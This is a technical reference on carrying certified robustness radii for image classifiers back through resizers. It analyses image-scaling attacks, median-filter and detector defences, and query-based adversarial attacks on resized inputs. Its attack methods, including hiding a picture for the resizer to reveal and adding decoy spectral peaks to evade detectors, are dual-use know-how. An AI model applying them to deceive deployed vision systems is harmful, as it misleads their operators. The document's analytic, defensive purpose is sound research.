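A widened cubic has both overlapping windows and negative weights. With a = −0.5 and s = 4, each window is sixteen pixels wide in each direction, and the outer eight weights are negative. They add up to −0.086, so the absolute weights add up to 1.172. The L-infinity gain is 1.172² = 1.373, and

R = 0.73 r.

This is better than the 0.64 r of the fixed-width version, whose pixels all sit at the least favourable distances from the sampling point. The widened kernel's row sum averages over pixels at many distances. As s grows, the sum approaches 7/6, so R stays close to 0.73 r for large photographs.

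For the L2 bound we also need the column sums. Each raw pixel lies under four windows, and its weights there are the four fixed-width cubic weights divided by s. Their absolute values add up to at most 1.25/s, or 1.234/4 for the pixel positions that occur at s = 4. The Schur test gives

gain ≤ 1.172 × 1.234 / 4 = 0.362,

so R is at least 2.77 r, or 0.69 s·r. The constant image again puts the upper limit at s·r, which is 4r.

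The Schur test is pessimistic here because it replaces every weight by its absolute value. To reach the bound, an attacker would need a perturbation whose signs suited all the overlapping windows at once, and a pixel with a positive weight in one window has a negative weight in another. A direct calculation is possible because, away from the borders, W treats every position alike. The patterns it stretches without mixing are waves. If a wave advances by an angle θ from one resized pixel to the next, the squared gain in one direction is

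(3.256 + 1.015 cos θ − 0.286 cos 2θ + 0.014 cos 3θ) / 16.

This is largest at θ = 0, the uniform change, where it equals 1/4. The two-dimensional gain is therefore 0.25 in the interior. Pillow's border weights raise it to about 0.253, so R is about 3.95 r. The Schur bound alone gives 2.77 r, but computing the largest singular value recovers almost all of the difference.

The same calculation shows how much the antialiased resizers differ in their treatment of fine detail. To add a chequerboard of alternately brighter and darker pixels to the resized tensor, an attacker needs a raw change with an L2 norm at least 4 times the chequerboard's under area averaging, about 8 times under the widened cubic, and almost 13 times under the widened triangle. A joint certificate for resizer and network could take advantage of the larger raw change that fine detail requires, but the carry-back rule must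 allow for the uniform change.

Exporting a model can change the parameter a by mistake. PyTorch uses −0.75 for its fixed-width bicubic kernel and −0.5 for the widened one. *Fix bicubic antialias export*, by the GitHub user justinchuby, corrected a tool that wrote −0.75 into the exported ONNX file in both cases. For the widened kernel at s = 4, that error would lower the carried-back L-infinity radius from 0.73 r to 0.63 r, so a radius calculated for the original PyTorch model would be too large for the exported one.

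### Six resizers at s = 4

The table uses pixel-centred coordinates, Pillow's border weights for the widened kernels, and a = −0.5 for both cubic kernels. It gives each radius as a multiple of the tensor radius r in the same norm.

| Resizer | L2 gain | L2: R / r | L-infinity gain | L-infinity: R / r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed-width bilinear | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
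| Fixed-width bicubic | 0.641 | 1.56 | 1.563 | 0.64 |
| Area averaging | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Widened bilinear | 0.251 | 3.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Widened bicubic | 0.253 (Schur bound 0.362) | 3.95 (at least 2.77 by Schur) | 1.373 | 0.73 |

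## Defences against scaling attacks, and what they do to a certificate

The way a resizer spreads weight over the raw pixels determines both its L2 gain and how easily an attacker can hide one picture inside another. Engineers can defend against image-scaling attacks by switching to a resizer that averages, repairing the raw image before resizing, or trying to detect attacks. Averaging raises the raw radius, the best-known repair method can lower it, and current detectors leave it unchanged.

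### Attacks as deliberate aliasing

Quiring and colleagues explain the attacks through signal processing. Regular sampling captures a pattern correctly only if it takes at least two samples per repetition. At s = 4 the sampling points are four raw pixels apart, so any pattern that repeats in fewer than eight pixels comes out as something else, which is called aliasing. Take a row that repeats one white pixel and three black ones. From a distance it looks dark grey, but copying every fourth pixel gives solid white or solid black, depending on where the sampling starts. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker designs the fine pattern so that its alias is a chosen picture.

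A resizer suppresses aliasing if it averages out fine patterns before sampling. The bound given earlier on the fraction of the image it reads is the kernel's area divided by s². At s = 8, the fixed-width kernels in OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 read at most 1/16 of the image for bilinear resizing and 1/4 for bicubic. Pillow 6.0 widens its kernels in proportion to s, so the bound is 4 for bilinear and 16 for bicubic. These values exceed 1 because the windows overlap and each pixel is counted several times. Lanczos kernels also have a fixed width in OpenCV (8) and a widened one in Pillow (6s).

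The attacker also chooses the size of the picture. TensorFlow 1.14 used the asymmetric convention (p = s · i) by default, so its bilinear and bicubic resizers copied each output pixel from a single input pixel whenever the scaling ratio was a whole number. An attacker could trigger this by submitting an 896-pixel photograph to a network that takes 224-pixel inputs.

These library versions date from 2020 or earlier, but in 2025 Trail of Bits found that libraries still varied in antialiasing and alignment. The firm identified each target's resizer by sending it test patterns such as chequerboards and concentric circles. It advises against relying on whichever algorithm seems least vulnerable.

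### Tests on three libraries

Quiring and colleagues drew 600 source photographs from ImageNet, 120 for each of five ranges of scaling ratio between 2 and 10, and paired each with a target of a different class. They used VGG19 to check whether the downscaled attack image shared a top-five label with the target. It did for every pair under every resizer tested in this round except Pillow's bilinear resizer, where the rate was 87% because some pairs had no workable solution. Widened kernels therefore leave the attacker largely in control of the tensor.

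These defences change how the raw image looks. The 36 participants in the user study saw three attack images per range of scaling ratios and marked which of three classes they could see: the source, the hidden target or an unrelated one. An attack succeeded only if the participant marked the source alone. Most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow succeeded at ratios above 5, but with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizers the participants noticed the hidden target every time.

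*Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (Kelly, 2024) surveyed people who had not been warned that an attack had altered the images. Few noticed, and even after learning of the attack they could not reliably tell altered images from clean ones. The study was small, and its participants, unlike ordinary users, were looking for hidden content.

Quiring and colleagues then tried to hide the changes from Pillow's users by letting two pixels change freely and the others change by at most 10 levels. Among 120 pairs at ratios between 4 and 5, the method never worked against bilinear resizing. It worked once against bicubic, and that image showed obvious traces of the target.

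### Attacking area scaling

The standard attack handles columns and rows separately and does not apply to area scaling, so Quiring and colleagues devised two others. One spreads a small change over all the pixels in a block. The other sets as few pixels as possible to black or white until the block has the right average. Both attacks always reached the target class, but they ruined the source photograph, with average PSNRs of 8.6 and 6.7 dB. The second typically rewrote about half the pixels. When they picked the source most similar to each target, the best 100 pairs averaged 16 and 12 dB, and the target was still visible.

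The pseudo-inverse for block averaging predicts the first of these results. It repeats each change across the block, so moving the averages by 100 levels takes an RMS change of 100 levels at any ratio. This gives a PSNR of 8.1 dB, close to the measured 8.6 dB, which corresponds to about 95 levels. A larger photograph therefore doesn't help the attacker hide the changes, although it does under nearest-neighbour sampling.

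Area averaging increases both the raw radius and the length of the shortest attack by a factor of s. In the earlier example, where r was 0.5 and the tensor change was 152, the certified ball therefore still reaches only about 1/300 of the way to the hidden picture.

The certificate also does not cover what is left of an attack aimed at another resizer. Suppose an attacker prepares an image for nearest-neighbour sampling at s = 4, with specks of 100 levels, but the operator uses area averaging. Each block average moves by 6.25 levels, so the tensor moves by 152/16 = 9.5 in L2, nineteen times the certified radius. Quiring and colleagues found that such remnants were too weak to produce the attacker's label, but the network did not always recover the original one.

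### The selective median filter

To remove the leftovers, Quiring and colleagues repair the image before a vulnerable resizer receives it. Their selective median filter works in three steps:

1. From the resizing method and the output size, find every raw pixel that the resizer will read.
2. Around each of these pixels, take a window 2s pixels wide and 2s high, and leave out all the pixels that the resizer reads.
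3. Replace the central pixel with the median of the remaining values.

A scaling attack concentrates its changes on the pixels that the resizer reads, and the median filter discards those pixels. To control a median, the attacker has to change many of the surrounding pixels, up to about half.

The filter stopped every attack in the first test. It restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attack images and preserved it for at least 98.9% of clean ones. A version that needs less computation, which copies a random pixel from the window instead of the median, restored the prediction for 88% to 98% of attack images. Both filters took roughly a tenth of the time that VGG19 needed to classify the image.

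An attacker who knows about the median filter can raise or lower enough neighbouring pixels to make the median equal the planted value. This attack began to work only when the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and even changing 20% left clear traces.

These tests cover particular pairs of pictures. Quiring and colleagues calculate the fewest pixels an attacker must change in a given window, but they acknowledge that this gives no general bound, because the number depends on the two pictures and their analysis has no class boundary. A tensor certificate provides something like a boundary, since it guarantees that the label holds within distance r. We still need to find how far the filter lets the tensor move.

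### The filter's gain

A median filter does not compute a weighted sum with fixed weights, so no resize matrix describes it. The carry-back rule still works if g is the Lipschitz constant of the whole mapping from raw image to tensor. When that mapping is a sequence of steps, *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) shows that the product of the steps' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on g.

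The median filter's constant in L-infinity is 1. If every value in a window rises by at most ε, every position in the sorted list rises by at most ε, and so does the median. *Strong Convergence of Continuous Median Filter Scheme* (Krämer and Laux, 2026) proves the corresponding property for images defined on a continuous plane. Brightening every pixel by ε raises the median by exactly ε, so R = r, as with nearest-neighbour sampling without the filter.

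In L2 the overlap between windows matters. The windows are 2s pixels wide and s pixels apart, so away from the borders each unread pixel lies in two windows per direction, or four in all. Let mᵢ be the change in the median of window i. Then

mᵢ² ≤ the largest dⱼ² in window i ≤ the sum of dⱼ² over window i.

Adding this up over all windows counts each dⱼ² four times, so the squared length of the tensor change is at most 4‖d‖². The gain is therefore at most 2, and the guaranteed raw radius is r/2. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) uses the same counting argument for max-pooling, which takes the maximum of each window. If no input lies in more than m windows, the constant is √m in L2 and 1 in L-infinity. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) proves that plain copying has an L2 constant of 1, so adding the filter can halve the guarantee.

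An example constructed for this reference shows that an image can reach a gain of 2. At s = 4 each window has 64 pixels, of which the resizer reads four. In the example, the other 60 are 29 black pixels, 30 white ones and a single grey one, and each grey pixel is shared by four windows. The grey pixel comes 30th in sorted order, so if the software takes the lower of the two middle values as the median, the grey pixel sets the output of all four windows. Changing it by 10 levels moves four tensor values by 10 levels each, an L2 change of 20. An attacker could change the entire tensor, at half its resolution, by changing one raw pixel in 64.

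If the software averages the two middle values instead of taking the lower one, the gain cannot exceed √2. The random filter has the same worst case as the lower median, because four windows can happen to copy the same pixel.

Fixed-width bilinear resizing loses more. At s = 4 it reads four pixels per block, so each unread pixel lies in sixteen filter windows and the filter's gain can reach 4. Multiplying by the resizer's gain of ½ gives 2 again.

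| Pipeline at s = 4 | Bound on L2 gain | Guaranteed R in L2 | Guaranteed R in L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | r | r |
| Median filter (averaged middle values), then nearest neighbour | 1.41 | 0.71 r | r |
| Median filter (lower middle value), then nearest neighbour | 2 | 0.5 r | r |
| Fixed-width bilinear | 0.5 | 2 r | r |
| Median filter (lower middle value), then fixed-width bilinear | 2 | 0.5 r | r |
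| Area averaging | 0.25 | 4 r | r |

The black-and-white example looks like static, and the filter amplifies changes much less on most photographs. Avant and Morgansen distinguish the global constant from a local one, which covers only changes around a given input. In a uniformly grey image at s = 4, an attacker who wants to lower a median by some amount has to lower at least 30 of the window's 60 pixels by that amount. Each pixel is in four windows, so the gain is at most √(4/30), or 0.37, and R is at least 2.7 r. An operator who wants more than r/2 could compute such a bound for each photograph, but this takes extra analysis.

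If the operator applies randomized smoothing by adding the noise to the raw image, the filter becomes part of the base classifier, and the raw radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) whatever the filter's Lipschitz constant. On a flat patch, the median of 60 noisy pixels has only about a sixth of the original noise, so the network may tolerate a large σ. However, the operator has to filter every noisy copy.

### Large substitutions and small changes

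A filter that blocks every hidden picture in a test can still have a worse guarantee than no filter, because the test involves much larger pixel changes than the guarantee covers. Suppose the 60 usable pixels in a window have the values 70, 71, 72 and so on up to 129, so their lower median is 99. An attacker can raise the median to 101 by lifting only the pixels at 99 and 100 to 101, which is an L2 change of √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2. To raise it to 199, the attacker has to lift 31 pixels by 70 to 100 levels each.

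| Shift in one resized value | L2 cost, nearest neighbour | L2 cost, median filter | Least possible cost per value if windows share changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 levels | 10 | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| 100 levels | 100 | 476 | 238 |

The last column allows for overlap, which can at most halve the change needed per value. Replacing a picture takes shifts of around 100 levels, and at that size the filter at least doubles the change an attacker must make. A certificate with r = 0.5 corresponds to about a third of a level per value. For shifts that small, the filter can pass the change along as readily as plain copying does, and sometimes more readily. Attackers can use this, and Gao and colleagues found most scaling defences ineffective once the attack also exploits weaknesses in the network.

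Coarse patterns of any strength pass through a median filter because they shift most of the pixels in a window together. Repairing images with a 3 × 3 median did no better than area resampling against the text that Zhao and colleagues hid in such patterns.

### Detecting attacks

Prevention alters every image, including clean ones. Kim, Abuadbba and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, argue that this can lower image quality and that changing the resizer can cause compatibility problems with existing software. They propose leaving images unaltered and rejecting suspicious ones, based on three signs of an attack: the image changes a lot when it is shrunk and enlarged again, it changes a lot under a filter that keeps the darkest pixel of each neighbourhood, or its frequency spectrum has more than one bright point. Together, the three tests were 99.9% accurate when the designers knew the attack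 method and 99.8% accurate when they did not.

Quiring and colleagues compared detectors in 2023 and found that not all of the methods worked. They set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate and tested it on equal numbers of attacked and clean images, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Counting bright points was exactly 50% accurate, because ordinary photographs have them too, and a car's radiator grille is enough to produce them. Shrinking an image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original by mean squared error was still 98.5% accurate.

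Their own detectors rely on the defender knowing where the resizer samples. Regularly spaced specks produce spectral peaks at multiples of the resized width, so for a 224-pixel network the detector checks frequencies 224, 448 and so on. One such method scored 100%. Another detector repairs the picture with the selective median filter and measures how much the picture changes. It scored 99.8%.

Smaller changes were harder to catch. When the attack added only a small black box to the downscaled picture, as someone might do to plant a hidden trigger in training data, the best frequency method scored 90% and the best spatial one 76%. Attackers who knew the method could also evade the frequency detectors by adding decoy peaks. This reduced the accuracy of the previously perfect detector to 62%, while 99% of the attack images still produced the target's label. It also made the images visibly worse,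 with average PSNR falling from 23.5 to 19.4 dB. Quiring and colleagues expect the spatial methods to resist such attackers because the underlying filters do, but they did not test this separately. They recommend using detection alongside prevention.

ScaleGuard, the detector by Zhao and colleagues that compares a picture with nine smaller versions, also became somewhat less effective against an informed attacker. After the attack was retrained for one round to evade it, ScaleGuard rejected 27.5% of attack images, down from 40%. It still cut the attack's success rate from 42.5% to 15%. ScaleGuard raised no false alarms on 70 clean pictures, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%, and Zhao and colleagues say that it is no guarantee.

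### When a detector can support a certificate

A system with a detector can either return a label or reject the image, so a useful guarantee would be that every change to the raw image up to some length R′ either leaves the label unchanged or triggers a rejection. The tensor certificate already ensures this for changes shorter than r/g. Claiming a larger R′ requires a proof that the detector rejects every change between r/g and R′ that would alter the label. A perfect score on several hundred attack images cannot prove this, because none of those images tests the region just outside the certified ball. For the 896-pixel photograph under nearest-neighbour sampling with r = 0.5, a change at the edge of the ball has an RMS of 0.08 grey levels.

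One can build a detector with a proof, and a simple design worked out here shows how demanding the proof is. Let W₁ be the matrix for nearest-neighbour sampling and W₂ the matrix for area averaging. The network receives W₁x, and the detector computes

S(x) = ‖W₁x − W₂x‖,

the distance between the two small pictures. It accepts the image only if S(x) is at most a threshold τ. If the detector accepts both the clean image x and the altered image x + d, the triangle inequality gives

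‖W₁d‖ ≤ S(x) + ‖W₂d‖ + S(x + d) ≤ 2τ + ‖d‖/s.

The label therefore holds for every accepted change d with ‖d‖ ≤ s(r − 2τ). With s = 4 and τ close to zero, this bound approaches 4r, the radius for area averaging, even though the network still receives copied pixels.

The new radius exceeds the old one only if τ is below r(1 − 1/s)/2. With r = 0.5 and s = 4, the limit is 0.19, which corresponds to an RMS difference of about an eighth of a grey level between the copied pixels and their block averages. In a photograph where this difference is five levels, S(x) is 7.6, forty times the limit. A detector with τ low enough to enlarge the certified radius would therefore reject that photograph even if no one had altered it.

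## Small adversarial perturbations sent through the resizer

An attacker who only wants a wrong label can add a small adversarial perturbation to the raw image instead of hiding a whole picture in it, provided that the perturbation survives the resizer. Gao and colleagues attacked the full pipeline of defence, resizer and network in this way, and found that four of five defences against image-scaling attacks still left the attacker with an advantage. Most of that advantage disappears when one measures the perturbation in the plain L2 norm, which certificates use.

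### Searching the directions that survive

Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit images but sees only the resulting labels. HopSkipJump, one of the two attacks they build on, starts from an image that already gets a wrong label and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change back. It then makes many copies of the image with small random noise added, checks which copies get the wrong label, and uses the results to estimate which way to move next. It repeats these steps for thousands of queries.

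Probing with random noise on the raw image is inefficient. If a resizer copies pixels at s = 3, only one raw value in nine reaches the network, so on average eight ninths of the noise's squared length cannot affect the label. The attack has no way to separate this part from the rest, and much of it remains in the final perturbation.

The remedy is to draw random noise u at the size of the resized tensor and convert it into raw noise U. Finding a U that satisfies WU = u exactly would require solving an image-scaling attack for every sample, so Gao and colleagues instead take the gradient of ‖WU − u‖² at U = 0, which is −2Wᵀu. Apart from its sign and scale, the raw noise is then Wᵀu. This lies in the row space of W, which is spanned by the n directions that survive resizing, so restricting the search to it loses nothing, as with the pseudo-inverse.

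This shortcut should be exact in their main experiments, which used OpenCV's bilinear resizer at ratios of 3 and 5. At those ratios the resizer copies single pixels, so WWᵀ = I and Wᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of W. In a comparison on 50 face images, the slow method gave a perturbation of 1.68 and the shortcut 1.72.

### Two ways to measure the same attack

Gao and colleagues reduced 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 672 × 672 pixels and used them to attack a ResNet-50 that accepts 224 × 224 inputs. They also used 1,000 CelebA faces to attack a ResNet-34 that judges whether a person's mouth is slightly open. They divided every L2 norm by the scaling ratio s. Since √N = s√n, this scaled norm is proportional to the RMS change per value, so it is a reasonable guide to visibility. To compare an attack with a certified L2 radius, one has to multiply the scaled norm by s.

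The table gives the median scaled norms for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. The last column, calculated for this reference, undoes the scaling.

| Attack | 10,000 queries | 15,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Plain L2 at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, 224-pixel image | 1.78 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Pipeline, ordinary noise | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 2.46 |
| Pipeline, noise in the row space | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
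| Pipeline with median filter, noise in the row space | 1.24 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 2.04 |

Attacking the network alone produces the largest perturbation of the four methods by the scaled norm, but the second smallest by the plain norm. Attacking through the undefended resizer reduces the plain norm by only about 10% more. Sign-OPT, the other attack, gives similar results, with scaled norms of 0.99 for the network alone, 0.32 for the undefended pipeline and 0.74 with the median filter.

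The CelebA results show where the advantage comes from. After 10,000 queries:

| Image width | s | Scaled norm | Plain L2 | Success within a scaled norm of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 10.8% |
| 672 | 3 | 1.73 | 5.19 | 59.6% |
| 1,120 | 5 | 1.03 | 5.15 | 90.4% |

The plain norm hardly changes, as expected for a resizer with a gain of 1. A larger image spreads the same norm over more values. The success rates rise because a scaled limit of 2 allows a plain norm of 2 in the first row, 6 in the second and 10 in the third.

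Odd ratios also help the attacker. The scaled norm is a third of the tensor perturbation's norm at s = 3, but would be half of it at s = 4, where this resizer has a gain of ½. Gao and colleagues note that the advantage does not extend to L-infinity, where R = r at every ratio.

### The same effect in plain L2

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied the problem from the attacker's side, measuring perturbations in the plain norm of the raw image. They found that ordinary attacks become much less effective when a resizer precedes the network, but that knowing how the resizer works restores their effectiveness. Their attacker first shrinks the image so that the service's resizer leaves it unchanged, then attacks the small image and uses the pseudo-inverse to map the result back to full size.

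They attacked a ResNet-18 with 1,000 test images and 5,000 queries per image. Without a resizer, HopSkipJump needed an average L2 change of 3.6. With one, it needed:

| Raw width and resizer | Resizer ignored | Gao and colleagues' noise | Pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, nearest neighbour | 8.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 1,024, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 512, bilinear | 12.6 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
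| 1,024, bilinear | 25.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 512, bicubic | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 1,024, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The figure of 16.5 is almost exactly 3.6 times the scaling ratio of 4.57. An attack that ignores the resizer apparently changes all the pixels by the same typical amount, including those the resizer never reads. Dividing by the ratio gives 3.6 again, which is why Gao and colleagues, who used scaled norms, found that ordinary noise performed about as well on the pipeline as on the network alone.

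The linear algebra also predicts the bilinear results. Sitawarin and colleagues describe a kernel that reads four raw pixels at any ratio. At s = 1,024/224 = 32/7, its sampling points fall at distances f = 1/14, 3/14 and so on up to 13/14 past a raw pixel. In one direction, changing a resized value by 1 takes a raw change with a squared length of at least

1 / ((1 − f)² + f²).

The average over the seven distances is 1.574. Over two directions the average is 1.574², so a tensor change spread evenly over the picture becomes 1.574 times as long on the raw image. This predicts a length of 3.6 × 1.574 = 5.7, and the measured values are 5.7 and 6.0. At 512 pixels the sampling points fall at the same seven distances, so the prediction is again 5.7, and the measured values are 5.5 and 5.9. Doubling the width of the photograph did not make the attack noticeably longer. For bicubic at 1,024 pixels,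 the same method predicts 4.3 with a = −0.75 and 4.5 with a = −0.5.

The two papers seem to disagree about two-stage attacks because they used different methods to hide the adversarial example. Gao and colleagues first made an adversarial example for the network and then hid it in the raw image, which did worse with 20,000 queries than their joint attack did with 5,000. They hid it with an image-scaling attack, which reproduces its target only approximately, and an adversarial example from the first stage sits so close to the decision boundary that a small error can restore the correct label. With the pseudo-inverse, which reproduces the target exactly, the two-stage attack did about as well as the joint one.

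Both attacks require knowing the resizer. Sitawarin and colleagues identified the resizer on models hosted by Hugging Face in about 49 queries when the settings were common, and in 632 on average when the network's input could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels.

### Why four defences did not remove the advantage

The five defences were the median filter and the random filter by Quiring and colleagues, and the three detectors in *Decamouflage*.

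An adversarial perturbation needs to shift the resized values only slightly, and the median filter does little to prevent such small shifts. It does make the perturbation harder to find, though. Gao and colleagues give the example of the values 1, 2 and 3, where an attacker keeps raising the 2. Once it passes 3, the median stays at 3, and raising it further enlarges the perturbation without changing the median. With an ordinary gradient estimate, the attack on the filtered pipeline reduced the perturbation's scaled norm only to 2.31 after 20,000 queries. The norm fell to 0.68 when they computed the gradient as if the filter took a weighted average of the values between the 20th and 80th percentiles, which spreads the change over several pixels.

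That is smaller than the 0.94 for the network alone, so they count the filter as circumvented. In the plain norm, however, the adversarial perturbation is about 2.4 times as large with the filter as without it. A single example from an attack with full access to the network gives nearly the same factor, with scaled norms of 14.4 with the filter and 5.84 without it. The median filter therefore probably makes typical photographs harder to attack, even though its worst-case guarantee is only r/2.

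The detectors failed because the perturbations are tiny. The median attack on the undefended pipeline, with a plain norm of 0.84, changes the raw image by an RMS of about 0.18 grey levels, which is a mean squared change of 0.03. When clean photographs are shrunk and re-enlarged for the first test, they show mean squared differences of up to several hundred, so the attack is too small to stand out. Gao and colleagues report no detection rates, but their histograms of clean and attacked images overlap almost completely. The test with the darkest-pixel filter gave similar results, and the perturbations were too weak to produce the extra spectral peaks used for detection in the third test.

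Only the random filter removed the advantage. Averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel in a window equal weight, so its expected output is the same as that of uniform averaging. The network receives a single random draw, however, so this argument alone does not prove robustness. Gao and colleagues tested the filter with an attack that had full access to the network and again found no advantage. They also found none against OpenCV's area averaging or Pillow's bilinear resizer. In scaled norms, "no advantage" means that the raw perturbation is s times as long as the tensor perturbation, and s is also the factor by which these two resizers enlarge a certified L2 radius.

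### A commercial service

Gao and colleagues also attacked Tencent's image-analysis service with 100 ImageNet photographs and up to 3,000 queries each, at a cost of $1.18 per image. They counted an attack as successful if the correct label's score fell from above 50% to below 10%.

| Queries | Small image: scaled norm | Small image: success within 2 | Large image: scaled norm | Large image: success within 2 |
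|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.57 | 10.9% | 4.24 | 25.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.64 | 18.2% | 2.93 | 43.1% |
| 3,000 | 7.42 | 21.8% | 1.92 | 51.7% |

Large images gave the attacker a clear advantage per pixel. If they shrank by a factor of 3, as in the main experiment, the plain L2 norms of their perturbations were 12.7, 8.8 and 5.8, which are larger than the small-image norms in the first two rows and smaller in the third. These medians are too noisy to show which attack produces smaller perturbations in plain L2, because the small-image median rises between 2,000 and 3,000 queries, although more queries should only help the attacker.

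### Perturbations that take effect after resizing

An attacker may also be able to use the directions that resizing discards. *CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a system in which one model checks the full-size picture before another classifies the resized one. The attack adds a smooth, low-frequency perturbation that causes the wrong label and a fine, high-frequency one that counteracts it at full size. Scaling and JPEG compression remove most of the fine pattern, so the smooth one takes effect.

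The attacker doesn't know the exact preprocessing, so they train a generator for the smooth perturbation under varying image sizes and compression levels. The test set contains one 448 × 448 pixel image from each ImageNet class. Before preprocessing, adversarially trained models still labeled about 84% of the perturbed images correctly. After preprocessing, the average fooling rate on what the paper calls robust models was 96.3%.

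We can infer little from that figure about strongly defended networks. The eight models listed as robust are Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-v2-101 and four adversarially trained Inception variants. Only the last four had any training against attacks, and none of the eight has a certificate. Zou and colleagues mention randomized smoothing as a certified method, but none of the eight further defences they test is certified.

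The perturbation budget is also large. Each raw value may change by 16 grey levels out of 255, while RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, recommends 4 for ImageNet. At 4 levels, *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found that none of 13 black-box attacks fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on more than 17% of images. The success rate of one attack, which transfers examples from another network, fell from 87.39% on an ordinary model to 2.17% on a defended one. The paper did not test CAA, so how well CAA would do against the same models at 4 levels remains open.

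A change of 16 levels on every value of a 448×448 colour image has an L2 norm of 48.7. The certificates discussed so far cover L2 radii of a few units at most, or about two levels per value, so the attack is far larger than they cover. Averaging during resizing does not help much against it. Zou and colleagues found that the attack worked under area, nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, as one would expect from a smooth perturbation.

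The fine pattern matters mainly to the model that checks the raw image, since the classifier's certificate depends only on Wd. JPEG compression is not linear, so W cannot describe it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) finds that compressing an image can make it more vulnerable to perturbations of a fixed size added afterwards, because compression shrinks the region around the image in which the label holds. A certificate computed on the array the network receives already accounts for a smaller region, but extending the guarantee to the image before compression would need a separate argument.

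### Attacks as upper bounds

Any raw change d that flips the label puts an upper bound on D, the length of the smallest such change, to set beside the lower bound from a certificate:

R ≤ D ≤ ‖d‖.

Brau and colleagues point out that the largest certified radius an image can have is its distance to the decision boundary. So for half of the ImageNet photographs that Gao and colleagues attacked through the undefended resizer, no valid certificate for that pipeline could give an L2 radius above about 0.84.

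A failed attack gives no such bound. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed a better perturbation. A weak attack that succeeds can also mislead. The average of 16.5 from the attack that ignored the resizer is a valid upper bound, but it makes the pipeline look more than four times as robust as the 3.7 from the informed attack. More queries did not fix this in a related experiment, where the attacker had to produce a chosen label. The uninformed attack levelled off after about 10,000 queries and never matched the informed one, even with up to 50,000.

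An attack that takes the resizer into account can still be far from the best one. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests at 1,024 pixels with nearest-neighbour sampling, HopSkipJump with Gao and colleagues' noise needed an average change of 112.6 to produce a chosen label, while the pseudo-inverse version needed 33.3.

The two bounds bracket D only if they apply to the same network and image and use the same norm. For instance, Gao and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose accuracy on 224-pixel images fell to 35.09% under attacks of L2 size 3, so its true robust accuracy at that radius is at most 35.09%. The 2025 smoothing system described earlier certifies 29% at the same radius, but it is a different classifier, so the two figures don't show that either system's true robust accuracy lies between 29% and 35%.

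The resizer can widen the gap between the bounds. Suppose a tensor certificate gives r = 0.5 and the best known attack on the tensor has length 1. The bilinear resizer at 1,024 pixels has a gain of 0.867, which raises the lower bound to 0.58. If the attack is evenly spread, the upper bound rises to 1.57, and the ratio between the bounds grows from 2 to 2.7.

The certification method may also account for much of the gap. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compares lower bounds on a network's classification margin with upper bounds from attacks, for a range of L2 perturbation sizes. The bounds from α-CROWN, an optimised form of the method that REaaS uses, were extremely loose in almost all cases, especially for large networks. SDP-CROWN narrowed the gap considerably. Running a certificate and an attack on the same pipeline, with W as its first layer, would show how much a better certificate could enlarge R.

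## Certificates that count changed pixels or cover a patch

Some attackers change only a few pixels but change them completely. With values from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73, so a certificate with r = 0.5 does not cover it. Researchers have therefore developed two other kinds of guarantee, one for arbitrary changes to a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image and one for arbitrary changes inside a single square patch. Neither limits how much a pixel's value may change, so dividing by the gain does not convert them into guarantees about the raw image. The conversion depends instead on how many tensor pixels each raw pixel can affect.

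### Voting on a few visible pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, adapt randomized smoothing to certify against a limited number of changed pixels. Their classifier also takes a majority vote over random versions of the image, but it hides pixels instead of adding noise. Each version keeps h randomly chosen pixels and marks the rest as missing, using a code that no real colour has.

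A changed pixel can affect only the votes in which it is visible. If the tensor has d pixels and the attacker changes k of them, the probability that a vote includes at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, h) / C(d, h),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The attacker cannot move any label's share of the vote by more than Δ, so a label with a share above ½ + Δ is safe.

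For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi use 224 × 224 tensors (d = 50,176) and keep 1,000 pixels. For k = 16 changed pixels, Δ is 0.275, so the winning label needs 77.5% of the votes. At 35 pixels Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote can certify at most 34. On 400 test images, the classifier was right 61% of the time, and for at least half of the images it was certified to stay right if an attacker changed any 16 pixels. Keeping 500 pixels raises the maximum from 34 to 69, but accuracy fell to 52.75%.

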